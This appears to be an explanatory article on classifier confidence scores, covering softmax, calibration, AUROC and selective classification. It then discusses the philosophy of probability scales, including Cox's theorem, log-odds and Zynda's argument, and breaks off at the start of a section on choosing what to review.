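# Probabilities and unnormalised scores as measures of a classifier's confidence

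## What a classifier's score is, and what it can mean

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort emails into spam and not spam, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers also produce a number, called a score, which people use to judge how far to trust the result. Some scores lie between zero and one and look like probabilities. Others, such as a distance or the raw output of a neural network, have no fixed limits.

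Users of a classifier would like to know when it is likely to be wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network has low confidence, and a diagnostic system that should hand the patient over to a doctor when its own confidence is low. Such systems usually use a threshold, accepting a prediction only if its score reaches a chosen value. A threshold can be set on any scale, at 0.9 on one and 12 on another, but the two numbers may mean very different things.

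### From logits to scores

A neural network for $K$ classes ends in $K$ numbers, one per class, which researchers call logits. A logit can be any real number, and the network predicts the class with the largest one. With two classes a single logit $z$ is enough, and the sigmoid function turns it into a number between zero and one:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88, and a logit of −2 becomes 0.12. With more classes, the softmax function does the same job for the whole list at once:

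$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If three classes have logits 4, 2 and 1, their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. These add up to 64.7, so the softmax outputs are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The largest, 0.844, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a simple way to spot errors in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still calls it the canonical baseline for predicting a classifier's failures.

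The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is called a probability because the softmax formula makes the outputs positive and makes them sum to one. The formula does not guarantee that 84% of the predictions with an MSP of 0.844 are right.

The MSP also depends only on the largest probability in the output. *Useful Confidence Measures* (Yona, Feder and Laish, 2022) gives an example with ten classes and two inputs, both with an MSP of 0.9. For the first input, the remaining 0.1 goes to a single class; for the second, it is spread evenly over the other nine. The gap between the two largest probabilities is 0.80 for the first input and 0.89 for the second, which makes the second prediction look safer. Entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, is 0.33 for the first and 0.54 for the second, which makes the first look safer. Different scores computed from the same network's outputs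 can therefore rank its predictions differently.

Scores also differ in whether a higher value means more confidence or more uncertainty. Some of the methods in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) learn an uncertainty score, which is higher when a mistake is more likely. Negating either kind of score gives the other.

The table lists scores in common use. Its last column gives the value for the three-class example with logits 4, 2 and 1.

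| Score | What it is | Range | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Largest softmax output | $1/K$ to 1 | Confidence | 0.844 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, the spread of the softmax outputs | 0 to $\ln K$ | Uncertainty | 0.52 |
| Max logit | Largest logit | Any real number | Confidence | 4 |
| Logit margin | Largest logit minus the second largest | 0 upwards, no limit | Confidence | 2 |
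| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the input's internal features to a class centre in the training data, scaled by the spread of that data | 0 upwards, no limit | Uncertainty | Needs the features |
| Negative log-likelihood | Minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an outcome | 0 upwards, no limit | Uncertainty | 0.17 for the top class |
| Stated percentage | A figure that a language model writes when a user asks how sure it is | 0 to 100 | Confidence | Needs a language model |

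Giving a score fixed limits is easy. Yona and colleagues divide the entropy by $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, so that it always runs from zero to one. Other work removes the limits. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) proposes replacing softmax-based scores with two margin scores on the raw logits.

### Range, order and agreement with frequencies

A score has three properties worth distinguishing. Its range is the set of values it can take. Its order is how it ranks predictions. Its agreement with frequencies is whether its values match how often those predictions turn out true.

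A score's range is easy to see but is the least informative thing about it. OpenAI offers developers a moderation model that scores text and images for categories such as violence and harassment. Its documentation describes each score as the model's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and shows a frame from a war film with a violence score above 0.8. It does not claim that eight in ten images with such a score depict violence. An earlier version, which a user copied into the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, stated that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI also tells developers that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model, so the meaning of a score of 0.8 can change even though the range stays the same.

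Order is what a user relies on when sorting. The standard measure of ranking quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel read it as the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with correct predictions as the positives when the task is to catch errors:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S > E)$$

Here $S$ is the score of a randomly chosen correct prediction, $E$ is the score of a randomly chosen wrong one, and ties count as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

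The MSP can also be used to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are of a kind absent from the classifier's training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on handwritten digits and then gave it random noise. The average MSP on the noise was 91%, which is absurd as a probability because none of the noise images contained a digit. But most real digits scored higher still, so the MSP was quite useful for ranking inputs and separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

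Ranking also drives selective classification, in which a system accepts a prediction only if its score passes a threshold and refers the rest elsewhere. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, set it out with a score $g(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$. Coverage is the share of inputs with $g(x) \geq \tau$. Selective risk is the error rate among those inputs:

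$$\text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong predictions with } g(x) \geq \tau}{\text{all predictions with } g(x) \geq \tau}$$

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score ranks well, also lowers risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage, and the area under it (AURC) averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better. Since the threshold only separates higher scores from lower ones, performance depends on how well the score ranks inputs by likely correctness, as *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) states.

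However, a more accurate classifier gets a lower AURC even if its scores rank no better. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* therefore subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking at the same error rate and treats the remainder as a measure of ranking alone. Traub and colleagues dispute that the subtraction isolates ranking, citing earlier work in which the remainder still varied with accuracy.

Calibration is the name for agreement with frequencies. Guo and colleagues put it this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

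$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

No finite test set can verify this for every value of $p$, so researchers group predictions into bins by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, then averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

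where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ the total number.

Neither perfect calibration nor perfect ranking guarantees the other. *Are Model Predictions Probabilities?*, an explainer from Google's PAIR research group, describes a place where it rains on half the days and a model that outputs 0.5 every day. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives wet and dry days the same score. By contrast, a classifier that scores 0.6 on every correct prediction and 0.4 on every wrong one ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but is poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.4.

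A bounded score can also fail to rank judgments by how likely they are to be correct. *SCOPE* (2026) reports a test of language models as judges of which of two answers is better. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, each gave five verdicts per question, and the share that agreed with the majority served as the confidence. Voting raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, but in five of six comparisons the agreement share had an AUROC at or below 0.5, so it was no better than chance at identifying which judgments to trust. The result covers only two models, and five votes on a two-way question can only give a share of 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which leaves little room for ranking. Still, someone who saw "0.8" next to a verdict would have had difficulty telling how little it indicated about whether the verdict was correct.

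### Four cases

Crossing range with calibration gives four kinds of score, and each has a familiar example.

Logistic regression is the usual example of a classifier whose score is bounded and calibrated. It adds up weighted features of the input and passes the sum through the sigmoid. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, plots the model's outputs against observed frequencies on simulated data, and the two agree closely. The data favoured the model because they followed the linear pattern it assumes. On the same data, naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1 because two of the features repeated information from others.

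Before the sigmoid, the logistic regression's output is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is unbounded but carries the same information as the probability. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 1.39, and 0.99 becomes 4.60. If the model is calibrated, 80% of the cases with log-odds of 1.39 belong to the positive class. Every log-odds value translates into a fixed frequency in this way, so calling the scale "unnormalised" would be misleading.

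The best-known example of scores that are bounded but uncalibrated comes from Guo and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, they compared a 5-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network of a 2016 design. Both networks' scores were softmax outputs, which lie between 0 and 1. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training continues to reduce the loss by making the network more confident. This 2017 finding describes the image networks of its day, not neural networks in general. Dividing all the logits by one fitted number often removes much of the overconfidence, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern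 Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves classification accuracy unchanged.

The remaining scores are unbounded, and only their order is meaningful. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, used the max logit to detect OOD images. With a network for 1,000 kinds of object, it reached an average AUROC of 87.2%, compared with 85.2% for the MSP, so the ranking was useful. But a max logit of 14 doesn't correspond to any particular frequency. Adding 100 to every logit would raise it to 114 without changing the network's predictions, its softmax outputs or the ranking of inputs by max logit.

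### Ten predictions on two scales

In an invented example, a classifier makes ten predictions, six correct and four wrong. Each prediction has a score A between zero and one, and a score $B = 5\ln\frac{A}{1-A} - 4$, which is an arbitrary stretch and shift of A's log-odds. The formula is monotone, so it changes the values but keeps their order.

| Prediction | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
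| 1 | correct | 0.98 | 15.5 |
| 2 | correct | 0.95 | 10.7 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.92 | 8.2 |
| 4 | correct | 0.90 | 7.0 |
| 5 | correct | 0.85 | 4.7 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.78 | 2.3 |
| 7 | correct | 0.74 | 1.2 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.68 | −0.2 |
| 9 | correct | 0.58 | −2.4 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.52 | −3.6 |

Six correct and four wrong predictions make 24 pairs. Predictions 1 and 2 outrank all four wrong ones, which gives 8 pairs in the right order. Predictions 4 and 5 outrank three each, prediction 7 outranks two, and prediction 9 outranks one. The total is 17, so the AUROC of score A is 17/24, or 0.71. Score B gives the same count, because the count depends only on which score in each pair is larger. Google's *ROC and AUC*, a page of its machine learning course, calls the measure "scale-invariant" for this reason.

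A threshold also accepts the same predictions on both scores if it is converted with the same formula. Accepting every prediction above 0.8 on score A is equivalent to accepting every prediction above 2.9 on score B. In both cases the system accepts predictions 1 to 5, for a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 20%. The AURC is 0.25 on both scales.

For the ECE of score A, take bins of width 0.2. The top bin holds predictions 1 to 5, with an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.12. The next holds predictions 6 to 8, with an average of 0.73 and an accuracy of 0.33, a gap of 0.40. The last two predictions average 0.55 with an accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0.05. Weighted by size,

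$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.12 + 0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.19.$$

Ten predictions are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation makes sense. It doesn't make sense for score B, where none of the ten values even falls between zero and one. The top five average 9.2, and subtracting an accuracy of 0.80 gives 8.4, which has no meaning because the score and the accuracy are on different scales.

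Anyone who knows the formula can undo it to recover score A, but a user with only score B might apply the ordinary sigmoid, as is usual with logits. The results again lie between zero and one, and the AUROC is still 17/24, but the calibration is worse, with an ECE of 0.35 at the same bin width.

Some decisions need only the order of a classifier's scores, while others need the scores to match observed frequencies. A clinic that sends a specialist the tenth of scans its classifier is least certain about only needs to rank the scans. A patient deciding whether a 3% chance of disease justifies an operation needs a score of 3% to mean that about 3% of patients with that score have the disease.

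## Probability, odds and log-odds as scales for the same belief

A calibrated model that gives a patient a 3% chance of disease could equally report odds of about 1 to 32, or log-odds of about −3.48. Only the first is called a probability, and only its scale is restricted to values between zero and one. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether that restriction is part of what a probability is or a convention, like measuring temperature in Celsius.

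### Types of scale

The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the usual terms for such questions in 1946, when he classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning.

| Scale | Changes that do no harm | What survives them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Which of two things has more | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | $ax + b$, with $a$ positive | Also how differences compare | Temperature in Celsius |
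| Ratio | $ax$, with $a$ positive | Also how many times more | Length |

A 20-metre rope is twice as long as a 10-metre rope in any unit, but a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Stevens also defined nominal scales, on which numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts.

An unnormalised score is ordinal because its values have no agreed meaning beyond their order. Degrees of belief are harder to assign to a type of scale. A percentage is a probability multiplied by 100, which suggests a ratio scale with certainty as its unit. Log-odds don't fit that scale because they are a nonlinear function of probability.

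| Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 20.0 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 6.91 | 30.0 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 9.21 | 40.0 |

The step from a probability of 0.5 to 0.9 is more than four times the step from 0.9 to 0.99. In log-odds, it is slightly smaller (2.20 against 2.40, using natural logarithms). Converting probabilities to log-odds changes the relative sizes of steps, unlike converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

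### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox asked what would happen if someone set out to measure plausibility with no particular scale in mind. Write $(A \mid C)$ for the plausibility of a statement $A$ given background information $C$. Cox imposed roughly these conditions:

- Plausibility is a single real number, and logically equivalent statements get the same one.
- The plausibility of "not $A$" depends only on the plausibility of $A$.
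- The plausibility of "$A$ and $B$" depends only on the plausibility of $B$, and on the plausibility of $A$ once $B$ is given.

The last condition matches how people judge whether a parcel will arrive tomorrow with its contents intact. They consider how likely it is to arrive, and then how likely the contents are to be intact if it does. Call the function that combines the two judgments $F$, and assume that it is smooth and increasing. With three statements there are two ways to group them, and both must give the same answer:

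$$F(F(x,y),z) = F(x,F(y,z))$$

Ordinary multiplication satisfies this equation. Cox showed that every suitable solution becomes multiplication when some increasing function $w$ relabels the plausibilities, so that $w(F(x,y)) = w(x)\,w(y)$. The condition on "not $A$" then implies that, for some power $m$, the values of $w^m$ for $A$ and "not $A$" add up to one. With $p = w^m$, the relabelled numbers follow the rules of probability.

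Log-odds also meet Cox's conditions, so plausibility doesn't have to run from zero to one. On the log-odds scale, going from $A$ to "not $A$" reverses the sign, which is simpler than subtracting from one. Combining statements is harder. If a parcel has a 0.9 chance of arriving and a 0.9 chance of being intact if it arrives, the chance of both is 0.81. In log-odds, 2.20 and 2.20 combine to give 1.45, and the quickest way to calculate this is to convert to probabilities and back. The squares of probabilities also meet the conditions. They multiply as usual, but the square roots of the values for $A$ and "not $A$" add up to one, instead of the values themselves. Cox argued that any sensible scale can be converted into probability, and the rules for "and" and "or" are simplest on the probability scale.

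Halpern (1999), in *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, showed that the theorem fails in finite domains. Finitely many statements have finitely many plausibilities, so the equation for $F$ has to hold only for the combinations that arise, which is not enough to ensure that $F$ is multiplication on a relabelled scale. Halpern constructed a case that meets the conditions but that no relabelling turns into probability, and suggested that Cox's assumptions are insufficient even for infinite domains.

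Halpern had presented the counterexample at a conference in 1996, and Snow replied before the journal version appeared. In *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains* (1998), Snow pointed out that Halpern himself had named an assumption that would defeat the counterexample, and argued that Cox had made it. On this account Cox's theorem holds, but people who cite it have to accept the extra assumption. Later in 1999, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern gave several sets of assumptions that yield a theorem of Cox's kind, and called them all "rather strong" and arguably not natural. One known repair requires so many statements that their plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every possible value, which someone assessing ten possible diagnoses has no obvious reason to accept.

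The dispute doesn't affect odds or log-odds, which are by definition probabilities on a different scale. It weakens the broader claim that every reasonable way of grading belief must be probability under another name. That claim also depends partly on Cox's opening condition, which rules out any theory that describes a belief with two numbers, such as a lower and an upper bound.

### Adding up evidence

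Log-odds are most useful when evidence arrives piece by piece. Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, takes logarithms of both sides so that updating becomes addition. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $e$:

$$\ln\frac{P(H \mid e)}{P(\text{not } H \mid e)} = \ln\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} + \ln\frac{P(e \mid H)}{P(e \mid \text{not } H)}$$

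The left side is the new log-odds, and the first term on the right is the old log-odds. The last term is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The statistician I. J. Good called this logarithm the weight of evidence. He had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German naval codes during the Second World War, when the codebreakers measured evidence in "bans". One ban of evidence multiplies the odds by ten. Good later recalled Turing's view that a tenth of a ban is about the smallest change in evidence that people can notice intuitively.

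The physicist E. T. Jaynes used the same unit but called it the decibel. In one of his examples, ten machines each produce one defective part in six, and an eleventh produces one in three. Someone picks a machine at random and wants to know whether it is the bad one. The starting odds are 1 to 10, or −10 decibels. A defective part is twice as probable from the bad machine, so each one adds 3 decibels. A sound part is 0.8 times as probable, so each one subtracts about 1 decibel. Five defective parts in a row bring the total to about +5 decibels, which is odds of 3.2 to 1 and a probability of 0.76.

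The same sum in probabilities would go from 0.09 to 0.17, 0.29, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.76. The steps vary in size although each part is exactly as informative as the others. This is the best argument for log-odds as a natural scale, because a distance in log-odds corresponds to the evidence needed to move that far. Moving from a probability of 0.99 to 0.999 takes about as much evidence as moving from 0.9 to 0.99.

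The simple addition assumes that, for a given machine, one defective part makes another neither more nor less likely. Ten newspapers that print the same agency report don't provide ten times as much evidence as one. The naive Bayes classifier in the previous section became overconfident because it treated related evidence as independent.

### Are 0 and 1 probabilities?

The table above stops at 0.9999. Each further 9 adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, and no finite number of them reaches a probability of 1. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* proposes excluding 0 and 1 from the probabilities, as mathematicians exclude infinity from the real numbers. He argues that Cox's theorem makes odds and log-odds as legitimate as probabilities. Probabilities of 0 and 1 have log-odds of minus and plus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can move a reasoner from doubt to either one,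 even though both look like ordinary, reachable numbers on the probability scale.

The difficulty is that the standard axioms of probability use both 0 and 1. In Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 version, all possible outcomes together have probability 1, which implies that an impossible event has probability 0. If a coin must land either heads or tails, the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1, so "heads or tails" has probability 1, while "heads and tails" has probability 0. Conditional probabilities can also be 0 or 1. For example, given that a die shows a six, the probability that it shows an even number is 1.

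Yudkowsky anticipated part of this, accepting that theorists would need to rederive results that rely on probabilities summing to one. He answered that a real die might land on its edge or disappear. But if we add those outcomes to the list, the probability of the whole list is still 1.

The argument starts from the premise that the two scales are equally legitimate, but if they are, an infinite value on one also can't settle what is possible on both. The logarithm of a length goes to minus infinity as the length shrinks to zero, yet the distance from a point to itself is still a distance.

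The essay is easier to defend as advice about belief. By Bayes' rule, someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of 0 will still give it 0 after any evidence to which the rule applies, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Statisticians have long used the name Cromwell's rule for the warning against assigning 0 or 1 to anything but logical falsehoods and truths, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule concerns which probabilities a person should assign to claims about the world, and it doesn't change the axioms of probability, which allow both 0 and 1.

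### Zynda's scale from 1 to 10

The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a more basic doubt about the scale in 2000. Zynda's paper, *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, concerns a popular way of showing that rational people have probabilities in their heads at all. The method starts from preferences, for instance between bets. A representation theorem then proves that, if the preferences meet certain conditions, they match those of someone who assigns probabilities to events and utilities to consequences, and who always prefers the act with the higher expected utility:

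$$EU = \sum_{E} p(E)\,u(E)$$

Here $p(E)$ is the probability of event $E$ and $u(E)$ is the utility of the act's outcome if $E$ happens. One of the usual conditions is transitivity, which means that a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water.

Zynda's argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that an agent's preferences meet the conditions. Then some probability function $p$ and some utility function $u$ represent them by expected utility.
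2. Define a new function $b = 9p + 1$. It gives 10 to a certain event and 1 to an impossible one. It is not a probability function, because for two events that exclude each other, $b(A \text{ or } B) = b(A) + b(B) - 1$.
3. Change the rule for valuing acts to match. Add up $b(E)\,u(E) - u(E)$ instead of $p(E)\,u(E)$. The total is always nine times the expected utility, so it ranks all acts in the same order.
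4. The agent's preferences therefore fit $b$ and the new rule exactly as well as they fit $p$ and the old one.
5. So the preferences alone do not show that the agent's degrees of belief are probabilities.

Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.7 and can choose between a bet that pays 100 if it rains and a guaranteed 60, with utility equal to money. The bet has an expected utility of 70, so it is the better choice. On the new scale, rain has a value of 7.3 and certainty has a value of 10. The bet scores $7.3 \times 100 - 100 = 630$, and the guaranteed payment scores $10 \times 60 - 60 = 540$. The bet is still better, and the ratio is still 7 to 6.

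Steps 2 to 4 are undisputed arithmetic. Experiments on choices between gambles have found since the 1970s that people often don't meet the conditions in step 1, but the argument would also hold for a perfectly consistent agent. The disagreement is about what to conclude from step 5.

Alan Hájek defends the view that rational degrees of belief obey the probability axioms. In 2008 he gave what he called a "flat-footed" reply. He said that the view is about probability as Kolmogorov defined it, and that a function that breaks the addition rule isn't a probability. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a recent draft paper, argues that this is beside the point, because beliefs aren't functions and the axioms require that some probability function represent them accurately. Another function might represent the same beliefs equally well, as inches and metres both represent the same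 length, so Hájek's reply works only if each belief has a single correct number.

Hájek and Lina Eriksson had gone further in 2007, arguing that nobody should define degrees of belief by preferences. A Zen monk might be so detached that he prefers nothing to anything else, yet he could still be more confident of one thing than of another. If beliefs exist independently of preferences, the failure of preferences to pick out a scale doesn't show that nothing else does. This is a good answer to anyone who treats step 5 as proof that degrees of belief are a fiction, but it doesn't help to decide between $p$ and $b$, because the monk could use either.

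Zynda suggested treating as real only what all the rival representations have in common. Many philosophers have taken that to be the order alone. On this view, an agent really does find rain more likely than snow, but "0.2 more likely" is a product of the scale. H. Orri Stefánsson (2016) defends a position of this kind, holding that comparative beliefs are psychologically real, numerical ones are not, and the basic rules of rationality apply to the comparisons. One such rule, from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, is that the order stays the same when we add to both sides a possibility that excludes each of them. If rain is more likely than snow, and fog excludes both, then "rain or fog" must be more likely than "snow or fog".

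Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg are among those who read Zynda this way, and they object that merely ranking beliefs by confidence leaves out too much. People choose instantly between staking a prize on simple arithmetic and staking it on an absurd conspiracy theory, but they hesitate between two theories that are about equally absurd. The natural explanation is that the gap in confidence is large in the first case and small in the second, and a ranking doesn't show the size of gaps. If each person has only their own ranking, we also can't say that one person is more confident of rain than another. And Bayesian accounts of science often depend on how much a piece of evidence should raise confidence, which a ranking can't express.

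Some of this can be recovered from comparisons. Stefánsson (2017), in *On the ratio challenge for Comparativism*, argues that at least some versions of the comparative view can make sense of claims like "I am twice as confident in A as in B". The usual method is to split events into parts. Someone who finds every face of a die equally likely is twice as confident of "one or two" as of "three", because "one or two" divides into two outcomes that are each as likely as "three". The method needs events that divide this way, and not every set of beliefs contains them. It also compares only one person's beliefs, so the objection about comparing two people still applies.

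*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* offers a way to keep both the magnitudes and the freedom to rescale. Its main analogy is length, which people normally measure so that joining two rods adds their numbers. They could instead use ten to the power of the length in metres. Rods of 0.2 and 0.3 metres would then measure 1.58 and 2.00, and the joined rod would measure their product, 3.16. Laws of physics would need rewriting too. Hooke's law makes the force on a spring proportional to how far it stretches, and putting the new numbers into the old formula would give a force on an unstretched spring. A formula adjusted to the new scale would describe the same physics as before.

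On this account, which the draft calls structural realism, Zynda's $b$ expresses the same beliefs as $p$ because it comes with a matching decision rule. Any one-to-one rescaling of probability can be given such a rule, which converts each value back to a probability inside the expected-utility sum. Log-odds qualify if infinity is allowed for events that are certain. But the same preferences do not always imply the same psychology. They could come from someone who distorts every probability and has an attitude to risk that exactly cancels the distortion. Structural realism rightly counts this as a different psychology.

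In the draft's last example, one agent thinks rain and sunshine equally likely. Another gives rain 0.8 and sunshine 0.2, but values everything 0.625 times as much as the first agent does in the rain and 2.5 times as much in the sun. Since $0.8 \times 0.625$ and $0.2 \times 2.5$ both equal 0.5, the two agents make identical choices. Both have beliefs between zero and one that obey all the axioms, yet they disagree about whether rain is more likely than sunshine. If preferences are the only evidence, this is a bigger problem than measuring belief on a scale from 1 to 10, because the second agent's beliefs aren't a relabelling of the first's.

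Zynda was right that preferences don't force anyone to measure belief on a scale from zero to one. As with length, changing the scale seems harmless as long as every rule that uses the numbers changes with it.

### Averages depend on the scale

People often switch between probabilities and log-odds without considering that averaging gives different results on the two scales. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.5. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.745. Averaging the log-odds, 4.60 and 0, gives 2.30, which converts back to a probability of 0.909. The chance that the event won't happen is about one in four by the first method and about one in eleven by the second.

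Both figures are arithmetically correct, and which one is appropriate depends on what the two numbers being averaged represent. If they describe two boxes of balls, 99% red and 50% red, and a coin toss decides which box to draw from, the chance of a red ball is 0.745. Averaging the probabilities is correct in this case because the draw is from a mixture of the two boxes.

How to combine two forecasters' probabilities depends on whether they have seen the same evidence. Suppose that both started at 0.5, and that one has since seen strong evidence and moved to 0.99 while the other has seen none. The combined probability should be 0.99, since the second forecaster has nothing to add. Adding their log-odds gives this answer, while averaging either the probabilities or the log-odds gives a lower one. If the two have instead seen the same evidence and interpreted it differently, adding would count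 that evidence twice, and some kind of average makes more sense.

Averaging log-odds has the clear advantage of giving the same result whether the forecasters update on shared evidence before or after averaging. If both forecasters learn something that is three times as probable if the event will happen as if it won't, averaging their log-odds gives a probability of 0.968 in either order. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.873 if they update first and 0.898 if they average first.

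When there are more than two outcomes, averaging probabilities has the advantage that the results still add up to one. Suppose one forecaster gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Averaging the log-odds of each outcome separately and converting back to probabilities gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9 and so need to be rescaled.

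If one forecaster gives a probability of 1 and another gives 0.5, the average probability is 0.75, but the average log-odds is infinite, so a single claim of certainty overrides the other forecast. If one gives 1 and the other gives 0, the average log-odds is undefined.

Which of two improvements is bigger depends on the scale. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 is a larger step than going from 0.990 to 0.999 in probability (0.10 against 0.009), but a smaller one in log-odds (0.41 against 2.31). A person who could win a fixed prize on a single event should care more about the first improvement, while an engineer who wants to know how much evidence supports a claim would look at the second.

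### What makes a number a probability

If the range is partly a convention, something else must distinguish probabilities from other numbers, and part of that is additivity. When two events are mutually exclusive, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Neither $b$ nor log-odds has this property. Additivity is also easy to produce artificially, since softmax outputs satisfy it across a network's classes however badly the network performs.

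Probabilities are also used to calculate expected values. With a 3% chance of losing 10,000 dollars, the expected loss is 300 dollars, and an insurer can use that figure to set a premium. Multiplying 10,000 by the corresponding log-odds, −3.48, gives −34,800, which is not an expected gain or loss. Decisions that weigh one kind of error against another rely on the same expected-loss calculation.

Additive numbers can go into this formula and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 60% of days. The forecasts for rain and no rain add up to one, and anyone can calculate expected values from them. But if a café uses them to decide when to put out its tables, the tables will get wet twice as often as it planned for.

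Philip Dawid studied how such failures relate to consistency in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). He imagined a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that all the forecasts come from a single set of probabilities that obeys the probability axioms and is updated by Bayes' rule. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, both over all days and over any subset of days the forecaster could pick out in advance, such as those that follow a storm.

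Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence. Even with a terrible record, a coherent forecaster must assign a probability of 1 to eventually becoming calibrated, and so cannot allow for the possibility of never doing so. The proof concerns only what the forecaster believes. Whether it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast also depends on the weather, and can be checked only against a record of outcomes.

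## Decisions that need only the order of the scores

Suppose an insurer's classifier labels 5,000 claims a day as valid or invalid, and the staff have time to check 100 of them by hand. They should check the 100 with the lowest confidence scores, and finding these only requires sorting the day's scores. A score of 0.7 doesn't have to mean that the classifier is right about 70% of the claims with that score, and the scores don't have to lie between zero and one.

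### Why rescaling makes no difference

A function $h$ is strictly increasing if a higher input always gives a higher output. For any two scores $a$ and $b$,

$$a > b \quad \text{exactly when} \quad h(a) > h(b).$$

Applying such a function, called a monotone map, to every score keeps the predictions in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. If the insurer also changes its threshold from $\tau$ to $h(\tau)$, it accepts the same claims with the same mistakes, so the selective risk at 98% coverage is the same. This holds at every level of coverage, so the AURC doesn't change either.

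Measures that use the values themselves do change when the scores are rescaled, even if their order stays the same. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) contrasts the AUROC with the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Squaring the probabilities keeps their order but turns a forecast of 0.9 into 0.81. If the event happens, the squared difference for that forecast rises from 0.01 to 0.036.

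Rescaling can't repair a poor ranking either. *proxymate* (2026) recommends replacing a score that has a low AUROC, for example by retraining the model or giving it new features, because adjusting the score's values can't recover the missing information.

A map that gives different scores the same value is not strictly increasing. For example, rounding to one decimal place turns both 0.93 and 0.88 into 0.9, so the insurer can no longer tell which of the two claims to check first.

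### Choosing what to review

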